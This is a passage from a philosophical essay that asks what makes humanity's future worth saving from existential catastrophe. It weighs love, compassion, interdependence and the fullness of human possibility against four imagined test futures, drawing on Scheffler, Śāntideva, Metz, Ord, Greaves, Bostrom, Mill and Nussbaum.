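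Another approach is to rely on love that already exists. In the 1970s, the Australian philosopher John Passmore described a "chain of love", in which we care about our grandchildren, who will care about theirs. The chain extends indefinitely but may weaken quickly. If each generation passes on half of its concern, the tenth generation after us would get about a thousandth of ours. In isolated comfort, where hardly anyone is close to a relative, the chain would barely exist.

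Scheffler avoids the problem by making humanity the object of love. His book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) builds on his earlier thought experiments about a world without successors and gives four kinds of reason to care about what happens after we die. Reasons of *interest* arise because many of our activities would be less valuable if humanity ended soon. Reasons of *love* arise because many of us love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction, much as we would be by the death of someone we love. Reasons of *valuation* arise because other things we value, such as singing, jokes, friendship and solidarity, would disappear, and valuing something includes wanting it to last. Reasons of *reciprocity* arise because future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for the value of what we do now.

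Meijers and Wolters (2020) point out in their book review, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, that love is arguably the most basic of these. People would hardly devote themselves to projects that outlast them if they didn't already care what happened afterwards. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, similarly suggests that our attachment to humanity is what matters, rather than what we contribute to it.

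The fourth kind of reason is the least convincing. In ordinary reciprocity, each side does something for the other, but future people do nothing for us, and we benefit only from expecting them to exist.

### What loving humanity justifies

In another review, *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Greaves objects that describing what we love doesn't tell us whether we are right to love it. Saying that we would be distressed if humanity ended is close to saying that we care, so the question "why worry about future generations?" becomes "why love humanity?", which isn't very different. She also thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect quadrillions of future lives largely because their existence makes one feel better while hanging out the laundry. Scheffler rejects this self-interested reading, but Greaves argues that his reasons then either just describe how we care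 or are moral reasons of the kind that utilitarians already accept.

The first part of this objection applies to any final value. A utilitarian who is asked why welfare matters also has to stop giving reasons at some point. Still, people have loved empires and cruel gods, so loving something can't be enough to show that it is worth loving. A defender of Scheffler needs to say what makes humanity worth loving, and Meijers and Wolters doubt that anyone can do so without appealing to morality.

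They also doubt that non-moral reasons are very important here. People in rich countries may have such reasons to reduce global poverty, but these are trivial compared with the harm poverty does to the poor. However, they suggest a way to make Scheffler's reasons weightier. If people alive today need successors to live valuable lives, justice may require us to protect the future for the sake of our contemporaries. Such reasons would hold even if nobody solved the puzzles of population ethics.

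Wallace argues that we love humanity as a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings, and that this love gives us no direct concern for individual future people. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified claim that we do love humanity, based on our reactions to descriptions of different futures. These reactions are some evidence of the feeling, but they don't show how many people have it or whether it would last if acting on it were very expensive.

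Wallace's distinction matters when we compare the test futures. Isolated comfort could keep the species, its music and its jokes, but it loses most of the personal meanings. If we love all of these, we have reason to regret isolated comfort even though nobody in it complains. Modest community does much better. Scheffler wants generations to continue "under conditions of human flourishing", and Meijers and Wolters observe that this may imply that numbers don't matter.

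Guided contentment is a harder case for Scheffler. He thinks that valuing something involves a disposition to preserve it, and founders who permanently fixed a way of life full of family and friendship could claim to have preserved what they valued. Sullivan's account in Big Think gives a better reason to object. She sees future people as fellow people with dignity, who will choose whether to continue the projects we start. On her view, the founders didn't love the people who would have to live this way, even if they loved the way of life itself.

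The theories of love disagree about whether we could love the beings in the successors future. The philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks, like Velleman, that we can love people simply for their humanity. But Bagley explains that Setiya means literally being human, which would exclude successors, whereas on Velleman's view they would qualify if they cared about things reflectively. Scheffler writes that what matters to us is "the causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker (2021) replies that we would and should care about those who come after us even if we were connected to them in very unfamiliar ways. That seems right if the successors know and value what we did. Wallace is warier of dramatic changes to human nature, since nearly all meaningful activities depend on our limitations. For instance, a marathon would mean little to beings who never tire.

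### Compassion for suffering that belongs to nobody

We can feel compassion for future people more easily than love, because compassion doesn't require us to know who they are. The best-known argument for extending compassion to everyone comes from Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk. His poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide for people who vow to become Buddhas for the sake of all beings.

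He begins by noting that other people want to avoid suffering as much as I do, so it is hard to see what is so special about me. I might reply that their pain doesn't hurt me. But my own future pain doesn't hurt me now either, and I still try to prevent it. I might say that everyone should deal with their own pain. But a hand will pull a thorn from a foot, although the foot's pain isn't the hand's.

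Śāntideva then denies that pain has an owner. Like other Buddhists, he thinks a person is only a series of moments and a collection of parts, as a queue is only people standing in a line. If there is no self beyond these, no suffering is really mine or yours, and the only reason to prevent any of it is that it is suffering. That reason applies equally to all suffering. If somebody asks why suffering should be prevented at all, he answers that nobody disputes that it should be.

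The last step can be disputed. The scholar Paul Williams objected that pain without someone who feels it makes no sense, so a world with no subjects would contain nothing for compassion to respond to. An egoist might also accept that there is no self and conclude that he has no reason to prevent anyone's suffering, including his own. Even if a person is only a series of moments, memory and intention connect the moments in one life in ways that they don't connect moments in different lives. Those connections may justify some special concern for one's own future.

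The comparison with my future pain doesn't depend on denying the self, and it is more persuasive. It shows that I can't ignore a pain just because I don't feel it now. If a pathogen released today would cause agony in a hundred years, we have a reason to stop it, whoever the victims turn out to be.

### Whether compassion favours an empty world

Compassion gives us a reason to prevent terrible futures, but preventing suffering is not the same as preserving life. If reducing suffering is all that matters, an empty world is better than one with a trillion wonderful lives and one toothache, because the empty world has no suffering.

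In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Karl Popper's suggestion that we should aim to minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Someone who cared only about minimising suffering would have to want the ruler to use it.

David Benatar reaches a gentler version of this conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, because it avoids pain, and no disadvantage, because nobody is deprived of pleasure. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that humanity should gradually die out by having no more children. He doesn't recommend killing anyone, because people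 who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to live.

Benatar's asymmetry fits some common reactions. We feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. A critic can still ask why an absent pain should count as good when an absent pleasure counts only as "not bad", since nobody exists to enjoy the relief or to miss the pleasure.

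On a less extreme view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not the worst kinds. Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* sets out an argument from plausible principles that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond some depth. This would make little difference to how we judge the test futures, which contain no torture or famine. But it could count against human survival in general, since any long real future will surely include some people who suffer terribly.

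In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson replies to those who use cases like Smart's to refute suffering-focused views. He argues that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would require killing everyone if beings with more welfare would then take our place, a violent version of the successors future. His reply shows that critics can't reject suffering-focused views for permitting mass killing and still accept traditional utilitarianism. But it gives people who rely on compassion alone no reason to keep the world going. If they only want suffering to stop, an empty world would satisfy them, even without the happy replacements a utilitarian would require.

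Buddhist ethics can answer the argument that compassion justifies destroying humanity to spare it pain, because it joins compassion to three other attitudes that people should cultivate towards all beings. Loving-kindness is the wish that they be happy, sympathetic joy is delight when they are, and equanimity is an even-handed calm that keeps the other attitudes from favouring one's friends. A ruler who acted on the argument would be neglecting at least loving-kindness and sympathetic joy. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, warned that each of the four attitudes resembles something else that people can mistake for it. They can mistake ordinary grief for compassion, and indifference that comes from ignorance for equanimity.

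This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Buddhist ethics to be only about removing pain. But it doesn't show that extinction is bad, because one can wish all beings well, and delight in their happiness, without thinking there should be more of them. An early discourse extends loving-kindness to beings still to be born as well as to those already born, but this too is a hope about how their lives go. Traditional Buddhists also have their own reason to oppose destroying the world. They believe the dead are reborn, so killing everyone would not end suffering. But they also hope to escape rebirth eventually, so it would be odd to read them as wanting human generations to continue for ever.

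Śāntideva's argument may support survival more than the four attitudes do. He says that others, like us, want happiness as well as freedom from suffering. If suffering matters without belonging to anyone, happiness presumably does too. In that case, we can't dismiss the happiness lost through extinction because nobody is deprived of it. Śāntideva doesn't draw this conclusion, and the argument still depends on the disputed claim about the self.

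If we judged the test futures by compassion alone, we would rank isolated comfort above modest community, which is an unattractive result. Nobody in isolated comfort feels lonely enough to be unhappy, while people in modest community have ordinary griefs, so isolated comfort contains less suffering. Adding loving-kindness and sympathetic joy makes it easier to be glad that people in isolated comfort are happy, but doesn't explain what is wrong with their lives. A person can feel all four attitudes towards strangers, and Buddhist monks and nuns give up family life to cultivate them. The Buddha praised good friendship as the whole of the spiritual life, but he meant friendship that helps people towards awakening.

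It makes more sense to want people who would respond if anyone needed help than to place great final value on compassionate acts. A person can act on compassion only if someone suffers, so valuing the acts that way would give us a reason to keep some suffering around, which can't be right. Modest community has people who would respond, since they look after one another. It is unclear from the descriptions of the other futures whether their people would too.

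### Interdependence as a fact and as a value

Interdependence is good only when it takes a certain form, if at all, and we need to describe that form. A tapeworm depends on its host, an addict and his dealer depend on each other, and two hostile nuclear powers each survive only as long as the other holds its fire. Nobody would list these relationships among the things that make the future worth saving.

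The southern African idea of *ubuntu*, roughly "humanness", is commonly explained by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Metz turns this idea into the principle that actions are right to the extent that they produce harmony and reduce discord. Without such a principle, the saying could just mean that nobody grows up or learns to speak alone, which is true but doesn't tell anyone what to do.

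Metz analyses harmony as a combination of shared identity and solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and cooperate on common goals. They show solidarity when they help and sympathise with one another for the other's sake. Either can exist alone. Workers and managers may identify with the same firm without caring how the others fare, and an anonymous donor helps people with whom she shares no way of life. Metz compares harmony to friendship or a loving family because it needs both. Discord combines a division into "us" and "them" with ill will.

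This explains why nuclear rivalry has no value of this kind, and it gives the clearest objection so far to isolated comfort. People there may cooperate as workers and citizens, and some may give to charity, but they don't share a life with those they help. Modest community has nearly pure harmony. In guided contentment, families and friends have harmony too, but Metz thinks shared identity requires people to cooperate voluntarily, without some manipulating the rest. The founders made the decision for all later generations, so their relation to them isn't harmonious, even if they meant well.

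A principle of producing harmony gives us a reason to prevent extinction, since harmony would end with humanity. But it also seems to allow terrible sacrifices for the sake of more harmony. In later work, including *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz instead bases morality on respect for individuals because of their *capacity* for harmonious relationships. This better protects individuals from being sacrificed in this way, but like Velleman's theory it starts from beings who exist, so it less clearly gives us a reason to make sure there are more. Successors with the same capacity would deserve the same respect.

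Other accounts of ubuntu include the unborn in the community from the start. The South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose describes a community of the living, the dead who remain present as ancestors, and those yet to be born. That would make extinction a break within a community rather than merely the absence of strangers. Someone who doesn't already believe in such a community may struggle to see how people who may never exist could belong to one.

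### Dependent origination and care

Buddhists have their own doctrine of interdependence, *dependent origination*. Early texts state it as a general rule: when this exists, that comes to be, and when this ceases, that ceases. They mainly apply it to a chain of twelve links from ignorance, through craving, to birth, ageing and death. In these texts, interdependence is less something to celebrate than an explanation of how suffering arises, meant to help people break the chain.

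Later Buddhists in East Asia gave the doctrine a warmer meaning. They pictured the world as a net with a jewel at every knot, each reflecting all the others, and modern teachers such as Thich Nhat Hanh used the idea to encourage care for other people and for nature. Seeing how much one depends on others probably makes many people less selfish. The doctrine can also give us an instrumental reason to avoid harming others, by showing that the harm often comes back to us. But a world of torturers and victims would be just as interconnected, so Buddhists need loving-kindness and the other attitudes to say which connections are good.

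Care ethics starts from a more specific kind of dependence, the need to be looked after. Every infant would die without someone's attention, and most people need care again when they are ill or old. Berenice Fisher and the political theorist Joan Tronto defined care as everything we do to "maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'" so that we can live in it as well as possible. This definition is broad enough that it would probably include monitoring asteroids.

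Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and paying attention to how the person who receives it responds. The last stage is difficult for existential risk reduction because people in distant centuries can't respond to us. *Altruism beyond time. Care ethics for future generations* (2025) considers how care might extend to them. One sensible way to handle this is to leave them able to correct our mistakes. The founders in guided contentment may have noticed needs and met them competently, but they made sure that nobody's response could ever matter.

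Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), puts more weight on relationships than Tronto and Fisher's definition does. She treats care as both a kind of work and a value for judging relationships, and dominating or exploitative ones fail by that standard. Isolated comfort illustrates the difference. Excellent clinics and schools there could do a great deal of the maintaining and repairing in Tronto and Fisher's definition, but if nurses and patients never come to know one another, the value Held describes is largely missing.

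Care ethics also points to a gap in the description of isolated comfort. Somebody has to feed, comfort and teach the babies, and it is hard to believe that people could do this well for years without forming close relationships. To avoid them, the society would need very capable machines, or children who develop quite differently from ours. Someone who thinks friendship is just one amusement among many should explain how children without close relationships would grow up able to enjoy the others.

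### Hope, humanity and intimacy in writing on existential risk

Two recent books bring values like these into the discussion of existential risk. In *Existential Hope*, Beard (2025) argues that our future depends on overcoming a sense of individual powerlessness and discovering shared hopes and a common humanity. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where SJ Beard works, describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. This sense has more to do with how people face danger than the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the phrase in 2015, which was the chance of an event that makes the future much more valuable.

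Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, reports that this hope grows out of courage in the face of danger, curiosity about its causes, and enough compassion to join others in dealing with it. Here compassion is mainly a motive and a means. Equally brave and curious people working together for money might reduce the risk just as well. But the book ends with Desmond Tutu on ubuntu and the importance of belonging. According to Cherry, it also concludes that the forces threatening humanity are already dehumanising the most vulnerable people. If that is right, helping those people and protecting the future often go together, though not for threats such as asteroids, which don't arise from oppression.

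Cherry, an Anglican priest, adds that the big question is the end of "humanity" rather than of the human species. In theological terms, he thinks what matters is whether there are creatures who are conscious of the divine nature they were made to reflect and able to love one another. This claim about final value goes further than Beard's practical advice. The successors could meet his standard without being human. People in isolated comfort might be able to love one another but not do it. To condemn that future, the standard would have to require more than the ability to love.

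The more ambitious *First Principles and First Values* (2024) is by David J. Temple, a pen name for a group of writers led by Marc Gafni and Zachary Stein. The book distinguishes the death of humanity from the death of *our* humanity, in which people survive but lose what makes them human. The group believes that values such as love and intimacy are part of the structure of the universe and evolve with it, and that societies fail to coordinate against global dangers because they lack a shared story about value. It calls the underlying problem a "global intimacy disorder".

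They define intimacy as shared identity between separate beings multiplied by mutual recognition, feeling, value and purpose. These ingredients are close to Metz's shared identity and solidarity, and the multiplication suggests that intimacy disappears if any of them is missing. But nobody has said how to measure them, so for now the formula is only a list. Like Metz's analysis, it would rule out isolated comfort, and people can accept that conclusion without believing that the universe itself contains value.

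The evidence is mixed on whether more intimacy would make humanity safer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons while they still distrusted each other, and used satellites to check for cheating. And close-knit groups have often been very good at fighting outsiders.

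## The fullness of human possibility

People in modest community have plenty of love. Yet some readers will feel that this future wastes an enormous opportunity, because humanity stays on one planet and perhaps never discovers, makes or becomes most of what it could. That reaction suggests another view of what to protect, in which a future is better the more human possibility it keeps open or realises. This view appeals to many people who work on existential risk, partly because it does not seem to favour any particular picture of the good life.

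### Three ways to measure possibility

The fullness of human possibility can mean at least three things. *Openness* is the range of futures that people can still bring about. A student who keeps putting off choosing a career has a lot of it. *Variety* is the number of good forms of life that people actually live, and a port with fishermen, nuns and jazz musicians has variety. *Attainment* is how close humanity comes to the best future it could have reached. A violinist has attainment if she plays as well as she ever could have.

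Guided contentment does worst on openness, because its founders closed off every alternative, and badly on variety, because everyone follows one way of life. But it might do very well on attainment. If the founders happened to pick the best way of life, a very large population would enjoy it for as long as the future lasts, and closing off the alternatives would have done no harm. Someone who thinks the best life has to be freely chosen will disagree, but she is including freedom in her definition of "best".

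Modest community is roughly the reverse. Its people could leave Earth or have more children in any century, so its openness stays high throughout. If the best reachable future is a large one, the community's attainment is poor.

| Test future | Openness | Variety | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated comfort | High | High, but only among solitary lives | Low if the best lives include love |
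| Modest community | High | Limited by small numbers | Low if the best future is large |
| Guided contentment | Very low | Very low | High if the founders chose well |
| Successors | Depends on the successors | Perhaps higher than with humans alone | Depends on whether their best counts as ours |

The entry for variety under successors may look surprising. Someone who wants as many good forms of life as possible might welcome this future, because history as a whole would contain human ways of life followed by non-human ones.

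An opportunity also counts just as much towards openness if people never use it. A civilisation could keep every option open for its whole existence and never take one. This makes it hard to believe that openness is most of what matters for its own sake, though it could still be very useful.

### Ord's account of potential

Ord's *The Precipice*, the best-known statement of the view, explains losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He deliberately didn't specify how the set of possible futures determines the amount of potential, so readers have to infer which measure he had in mind.

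Much of what Ord says about the stakes concerns what humanity could achieve. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his last chapter gives lower bounds for humanity's potential in duration, scale and quality of experience. In the Los Angeles Review of Books interview, he points out that a typical species lasts about a million years and that our galaxy alone has a hundred billion stars. On quality, he reasons from what people have already experienced. Anaesthetics have removed a great deal of pain, so we can probably remove more. Our best moments are far better than our ordinary ones, which suggests how good ordinary life could become. The reviewer in the New York Review of Books quotes his hope for "modes of thought beyond our present understanding", but finds his case for caring about the far future incomplete.

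Ord's picture includes more than pleasure and size. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, Ord (2020) writes that persecution has declined over the centuries but that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. He counts the treatment of billions of farmed animals among the remaining injustices. He also told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the brightening Sun will kill the biosphere in roughly a billion years unless somebody intervenes, and that only humans could.

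Openness matters to Ord as well. He calls present-day humanity "pluripotent", a word biologists use for cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. We might choose a unified future, or settle millions of worlds and let each develop in its own way. He adds that bad choices could squander some of our potential even after we had made ourselves safe. So he sees keeping our options open as a step towards using them well, which avoids the absurd conclusion that a civilisation should never choose among its options.

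Waiting loses us some options, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond our reach. But *The Precipice* puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, humanity could wait ten thousand years and lose only about two millionths of what it could have reached.

In a later work, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord measures value differently. He plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve and treats the area under it as the value of the future. Two futures with the same curve are equally good, even if the people in one of them could have done far more with their opportunities. On this measure, the unused options in a modest community add no value unless having options itself raises the curve.

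### Lost potential and lost expected value

Greaves tries to make "potential" precise, starting with the suggestion that it is the value of the best future still possible. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers this value. Her main counterexample is a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity ends.

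Suppose the best reachable future is worth 100, every other outcome is worth nothing, and the dictators' takeover cuts the chance of reaching the best future from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The best future is still possible, so the maximum is still 100 and humanity has lost no potential. But the expected value of the future has fallen from 0.5 × 100 = 50 to 0.01 × 100 = 1, a loss of 98 per cent. The concept of existential catastrophe should surely cover this kind of event.

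Greaves adds that, strictly speaking, perhaps nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. One could exclude such futures as too improbable, but then potential would depend on probabilities.

Another suggestion, which Ord also considered, defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as possible from now on. This assumes away what makes a tyranny bad. If everyone, including the dictators, behaved ideally, the future in the example would still be worth 100 after the takeover. Greaves concludes that, once we understand "potential" properly, definitions based on it are equivalent to those based on expected value.

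We could judge an event by how much value it turns out to destroy, or by how much expected value it destroys when it happens. Suppose the takeover in the example can only make things worse. Then there is a 1 per cent chance that the future would be excellent with or without it, a 50 per cent chance that the future would be worthless either way, and a 49 per cent chance that the takeover ruins a future that would have been excellent. If we judge by actual results, the takeover probably isn't an existential catastrophe, even though people had overwhelming reason to prevent it.

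If existential catastrophes are defined by their results, ordinary acts can also count as catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent tyrant. Greaves finds it a little strange to call helping the stranger an existential catastrophe, though she thinks this may do no harm, since nobody could have foreseen the result.

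Expected value can fall because people learn something, even if nothing has made the future worse. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, but the public still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing it and reaching a future worth 100. On the public's evidence, the future has an expected value of 80. If they learn the truth, that value falls to zero. Greaves therefore prefers to judge an event by what it would bring about, ignoring what it would merely be evidence of. On this test, the discovery isn't a catastrophe, because it didn't make the regime permanent.

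Among definitions based on expected value, Greaves favours "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" excludes a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century but does not affect later centuries. With enough victims, this would be as bad as extinction, but it is very unlike the dangers people worry about in practice.

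If Greaves is right, "potential" describes how much value of any kind we can expect, rather than a separate value that could compete with welfare or love. We still have to say what is valuable. Openness then matters because it raises the chance of good outcomes. People who want human possibility to be what makes the future worth saving therefore need to say more about which possibilities are good, and they could start with variety or attainment.

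### Existential hope

Expected value can rise as well as fall. If people overthrow the dictatorship and go on to reach the best future, expected value jumps from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an *existential eucatastrophe*, from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the origin of intelligence was perhaps another, if neither was bound to happen.

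This helps to describe what is disappointing about a modest community whose people never do what would have transformed their prospects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that this failure is itself a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because he compares us with the most we could achieve. They think it is more natural to treat a catastrophe as an event. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, there is no moment at which a catastrophe occurred.

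Increasing existential hope and reducing existential risk often require the same actions, as Greaves shows with an abstract model. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity settles other stars and 10 if it doesn't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely, so its expected value is 55. Settling the stars would then be a eucatastrophe, and an event that ruled it out would be a catastrophe, so making settlement more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. If the chance of settlement is only 5 per cent, the expected value is 14.5. Achieving settlement would then multiply that value by almost seven, while losing the chance would reduce it by less than a third. The concept of existential hope is therefore most useful to people who, like MacAskill, expect a mediocre future by default.

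Greaves leaves open whether we could do much to bring about any plausible eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of making the world robustly prepared for whatever comes, but Greaves points out that such preparations may work mainly by preventing catastrophes.

### Bostrom on better ways of being

Bostrom thinks the best reachable future may contain beings very different from us. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) compares humans with chimpanzees, who cannot understand our philosophies or the subtleties of our relationships. We may be just as unable to imagine what beings with much greater capacities would think and enjoy. The ways of living open to us are presumably a tiny part of what physics allows, and some of the others may be extremely valuable. He thinks this possibility is itself a reason to find out whether they are.

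Bostrom argues that this need not mean giving up our values for alien ones. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, a person who has never heard music may already value it without knowing. Posthuman ways of life could similarly be among our values already.

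However, perfect acquaintance with a posthuman life might require becoming posthuman. It would be no surprise if someone remade to enjoy that life then wanted it, and the founders of guided contentment could likewise say that the people they raised to love their lives want them. The comparison with chimpanzees also applies to suffering, since minds that can feel joys beyond our understanding can probably suffer in ways beyond it too.

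*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) makes the case by appealing to the reader's emotions. The letter comes from a possible future self, who asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life and says that life in Utopia exceeds it as much as the real sun exceeds the word "sun" written in yellow ink. To get there, people must live far longer, expand their minds and raise their capacity for well-being.

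The letter is more cautious than its rapturous tone suggests. Its narrator has no blueprint for Utopia, fears that pursuing it "will bring out the worst in you", and warns people to be careful about which emotions they remove, because every emotion has a function. *Transhumanist Values* adds that ideally everyone should have the chance to become posthuman, and lists the gradual loss of meaningful relationships among the risks. People who dismiss these ideas as techno-utopianism should at least acknowledge the warnings.

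Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left for people to do once technology could do everything for them. Paid work would disappear, and many hobbies would lose their point. There is little reason to jog if a pill makes you just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your head. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* notes that the same technology could supply feelings of deep meaning, so people wouldn't have to feel bored or aimless. The remaining worry is that they would mistakenly feel that their lives were full of meaning.

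Bostrom responds by looking for goods that would survive in utopia. He suggests pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, purposes people invent for themselves (as in games), and ties to other people and to traditions. The ties seem the most promising. If you promised your grandmother that you would tend her garden yourself, a robot can't keep that promise for you, however well it gardens. But this suggests that the goods most likely to survive are ones that a modest community already has.

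*Calamity Theory*, which criticised Bostrom's threshold for existential risk, makes a deeper objection in its chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. Bostrom's posthumans seem to enjoy everything good about human existence without its burdens. Drawing on Heidegger and later existentialists, the chapter argues that meaning arises because we are finite and vulnerable and must look after ourselves and one another with no guarantee of success. It also argues that we have no obligation to put transcending the human condition ahead of living and dying together better than we do now.

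The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a similar point in *Transcending Humanity* (1990), using Homer's Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and sails home to a wife who will grow old. Bostrom's narrator tells us to journey like Odysseus, but Odysseus was returning to an ordinary human life. Nussbaum is surely right that some virtues, such as courage, depend on limits. Wallace thinks nearly all meaningful activities do. But this doesn't show that our present limits are the right ones, since people in rich countries live about twice as long as their ancestors did two centuries ago and don't seem to love their children any less.

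### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of variety in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people should be free to try different ways of living so long as they don't harm others. In his view, nobody yet knows which ways of life are best, and we find out by experimenting. People also differ, so a life that suits one person may hold another back. And people develop their judgement only by using it. Someone who follows a custom just because it is the custom doesn't use his best faculties, even if the custom is good.

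This last reason is the most damaging to guided contentment because it applies even if the founders chose perfectly. Mill also thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, since he would give up all later use of the freedom that justifies letting him make contracts. The founders imposed a similar loss of freedom on people who hadn't agreed to it.

Mill feared the pressure of public opinion as much as the law, which raises a doubt about modest community. Where everyone knows everyone, neighbours can enforce conformity without any rules. People there are described as looking after one another, but many who grew up in villages will remember how easily neighbours who do this start to watch one another too.

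The argument from experiments has limits. Once people have learned which ways of life work, it no longer supports keeping the ones that don't. People also have to live through the experiments that fail, and if an experiment changes the whole species, there may be no second attempt.

### Hurka's perfectionism and Nussbaum's capabilities

Judging lives by whether they attain the best requires an account of what the best is. *Perfectionists* say that a good life develops human nature. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka identifies human nature with the properties essential to humans as living things, and argues that these include our bodily powers and our ability to reason about what to believe and do. For Hurka, knowledge is more valuable when it explains more, and achievement is more valuable when it coordinates many smaller aims, so running a hospital is a greater achievement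 than counting blades of grass.

Pleasure has no value of its own in the pure form of this theory, so guided contentment is only as good as what people in it understand and accomplish. They may do well in science or music, but they can never rebuild their own institutions, which is among the most complex things people attempt. Isolated comfort could rate higher than most people would expect, since a solitary mathematician can achieve a great deal, but many of humanity's largest achievements take close cooperation.

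A property isn't obviously worth developing just because it is essential to us. If humans turned out to be essentially quarrelsome, we wouldn't conclude that we should develop that trait. Successors are also a problem for the theory, because they would perfect a different nature. A perfectionist could drop the appeal to human nature and value knowledge and achievement wherever they occur, but the theory would then be close to one of Parfit's objective lists.

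Nussbaum instead lists *capabilities*, the things people are actually able to do and be. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She focuses on capabilities because people should be free not to use them. For example, a monk who fasts may eat as little as a man who is starving, but the monk could choose to eat.

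Nussbaum holds that everyone should have each capability up to some threshold, and that extra amounts of one don't make up for the lack of another. Guided contentment fails this standard because its people can't take part in decisions about how they live, and no amount of friendship compensates for that. Isolated comfort fails less obviously, since nobody there forbids friendship. But a capability in Nussbaum's sense requires suitable circumstances as well as personal ability. A woman in isolated comfort who longed for a friend would struggle to find anybody willing, so she would lack the capability for affiliation despite being formally free to make friends.

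A modest community seems to provide all ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list. So would a grander future, as long as its people could live alongside other species, which rules out a galaxy of happy people and machinery with no other species. We can't use the list to judge which of these futures is better, because Nussbaum designed it as a minimum that justice requires, not as a measure of how good life can get. The list also applies to people who exist, so it doesn't explain why a painless extinction would be bad.

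### Possibilities worth losing

Humanity also has the potential for terrible things, and losing that potential would not be a catastrophe. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari suggests two ways to allow for this. We could include only good futures in our potential, or we could say that extinction is bad because we lose the kind of future in which we fulfil our positive potential.

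Neither change settles what to do when one choice affects both good and bad possibilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100, a 10 per cent chance of one worth −100, and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 20. The expected value is 10 − 10 + 16 = 16. A treaty that ruled out both extremes and guaranteed a future worth 20 would raise the expected value by 4. But someone who considered only the good futures might call the treaty an existential catastrophe because it removes the best one. To judge the treaty sensibly, we have to weigh the bad possibilities as well as the good ones.

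Maheshwari also asks how anyone could tell that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't already done so. The philosopher James Lenman, whom she discusses, doubts that our history has a goal. We are living in humanity's childhood if it lasts another million years, and in its old age if it ends tomorrow. Ord could answer that an infant who dies was still an infant, but that reply relies on humans having a normal lifespan, which civilisations don't have. Defenders of attainment do better without the comparison to a human life, because they only need to claim that some reachable futures are much better than others. They can leave open whether any of those futures would fulfil humanity's potential.

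Another problem with openness is that more options can be worse than fewer. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three simple assumptions reduce measuring freedom to counting options. They assumed that all menus with only one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either alone, and that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which menu offers more. Under these assumptions, ten kinds of tyranny offer more freedom than a choice between two excellent societies. Amartya Sen and others responded that the quality of the options has to count, so here too we need some idea of what is good before we can measure possibility.

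Even a single extra option can do harm. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that having a choice can expose people to pressure they would otherwise escape. For example, a robber has reason to threaten a shop assistant only if the assistant can open the safe. Humanity's ability to make a pathogen that could kill everyone is also a harmful option to have. A defender of openness can reply that this ability threatens all our other options, so giving it up leaves us with more options overall. This is a good reply, but it applies only to options that endanger other options, so it doesn't help us decide whether to regret losing the option of, say, a world in which people hunt whales.

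People also close off some forms of life by living others. Bostrom points out that nobody can both break any habit easily and form habits that are hard to break. On a larger scale, once farmers fence a plain, nomads can no longer cross it with their herds. And if most people took drugs that tripled their intelligence, the few who refused might still live as ordinary humans, but in a world where they were no longer much needed.

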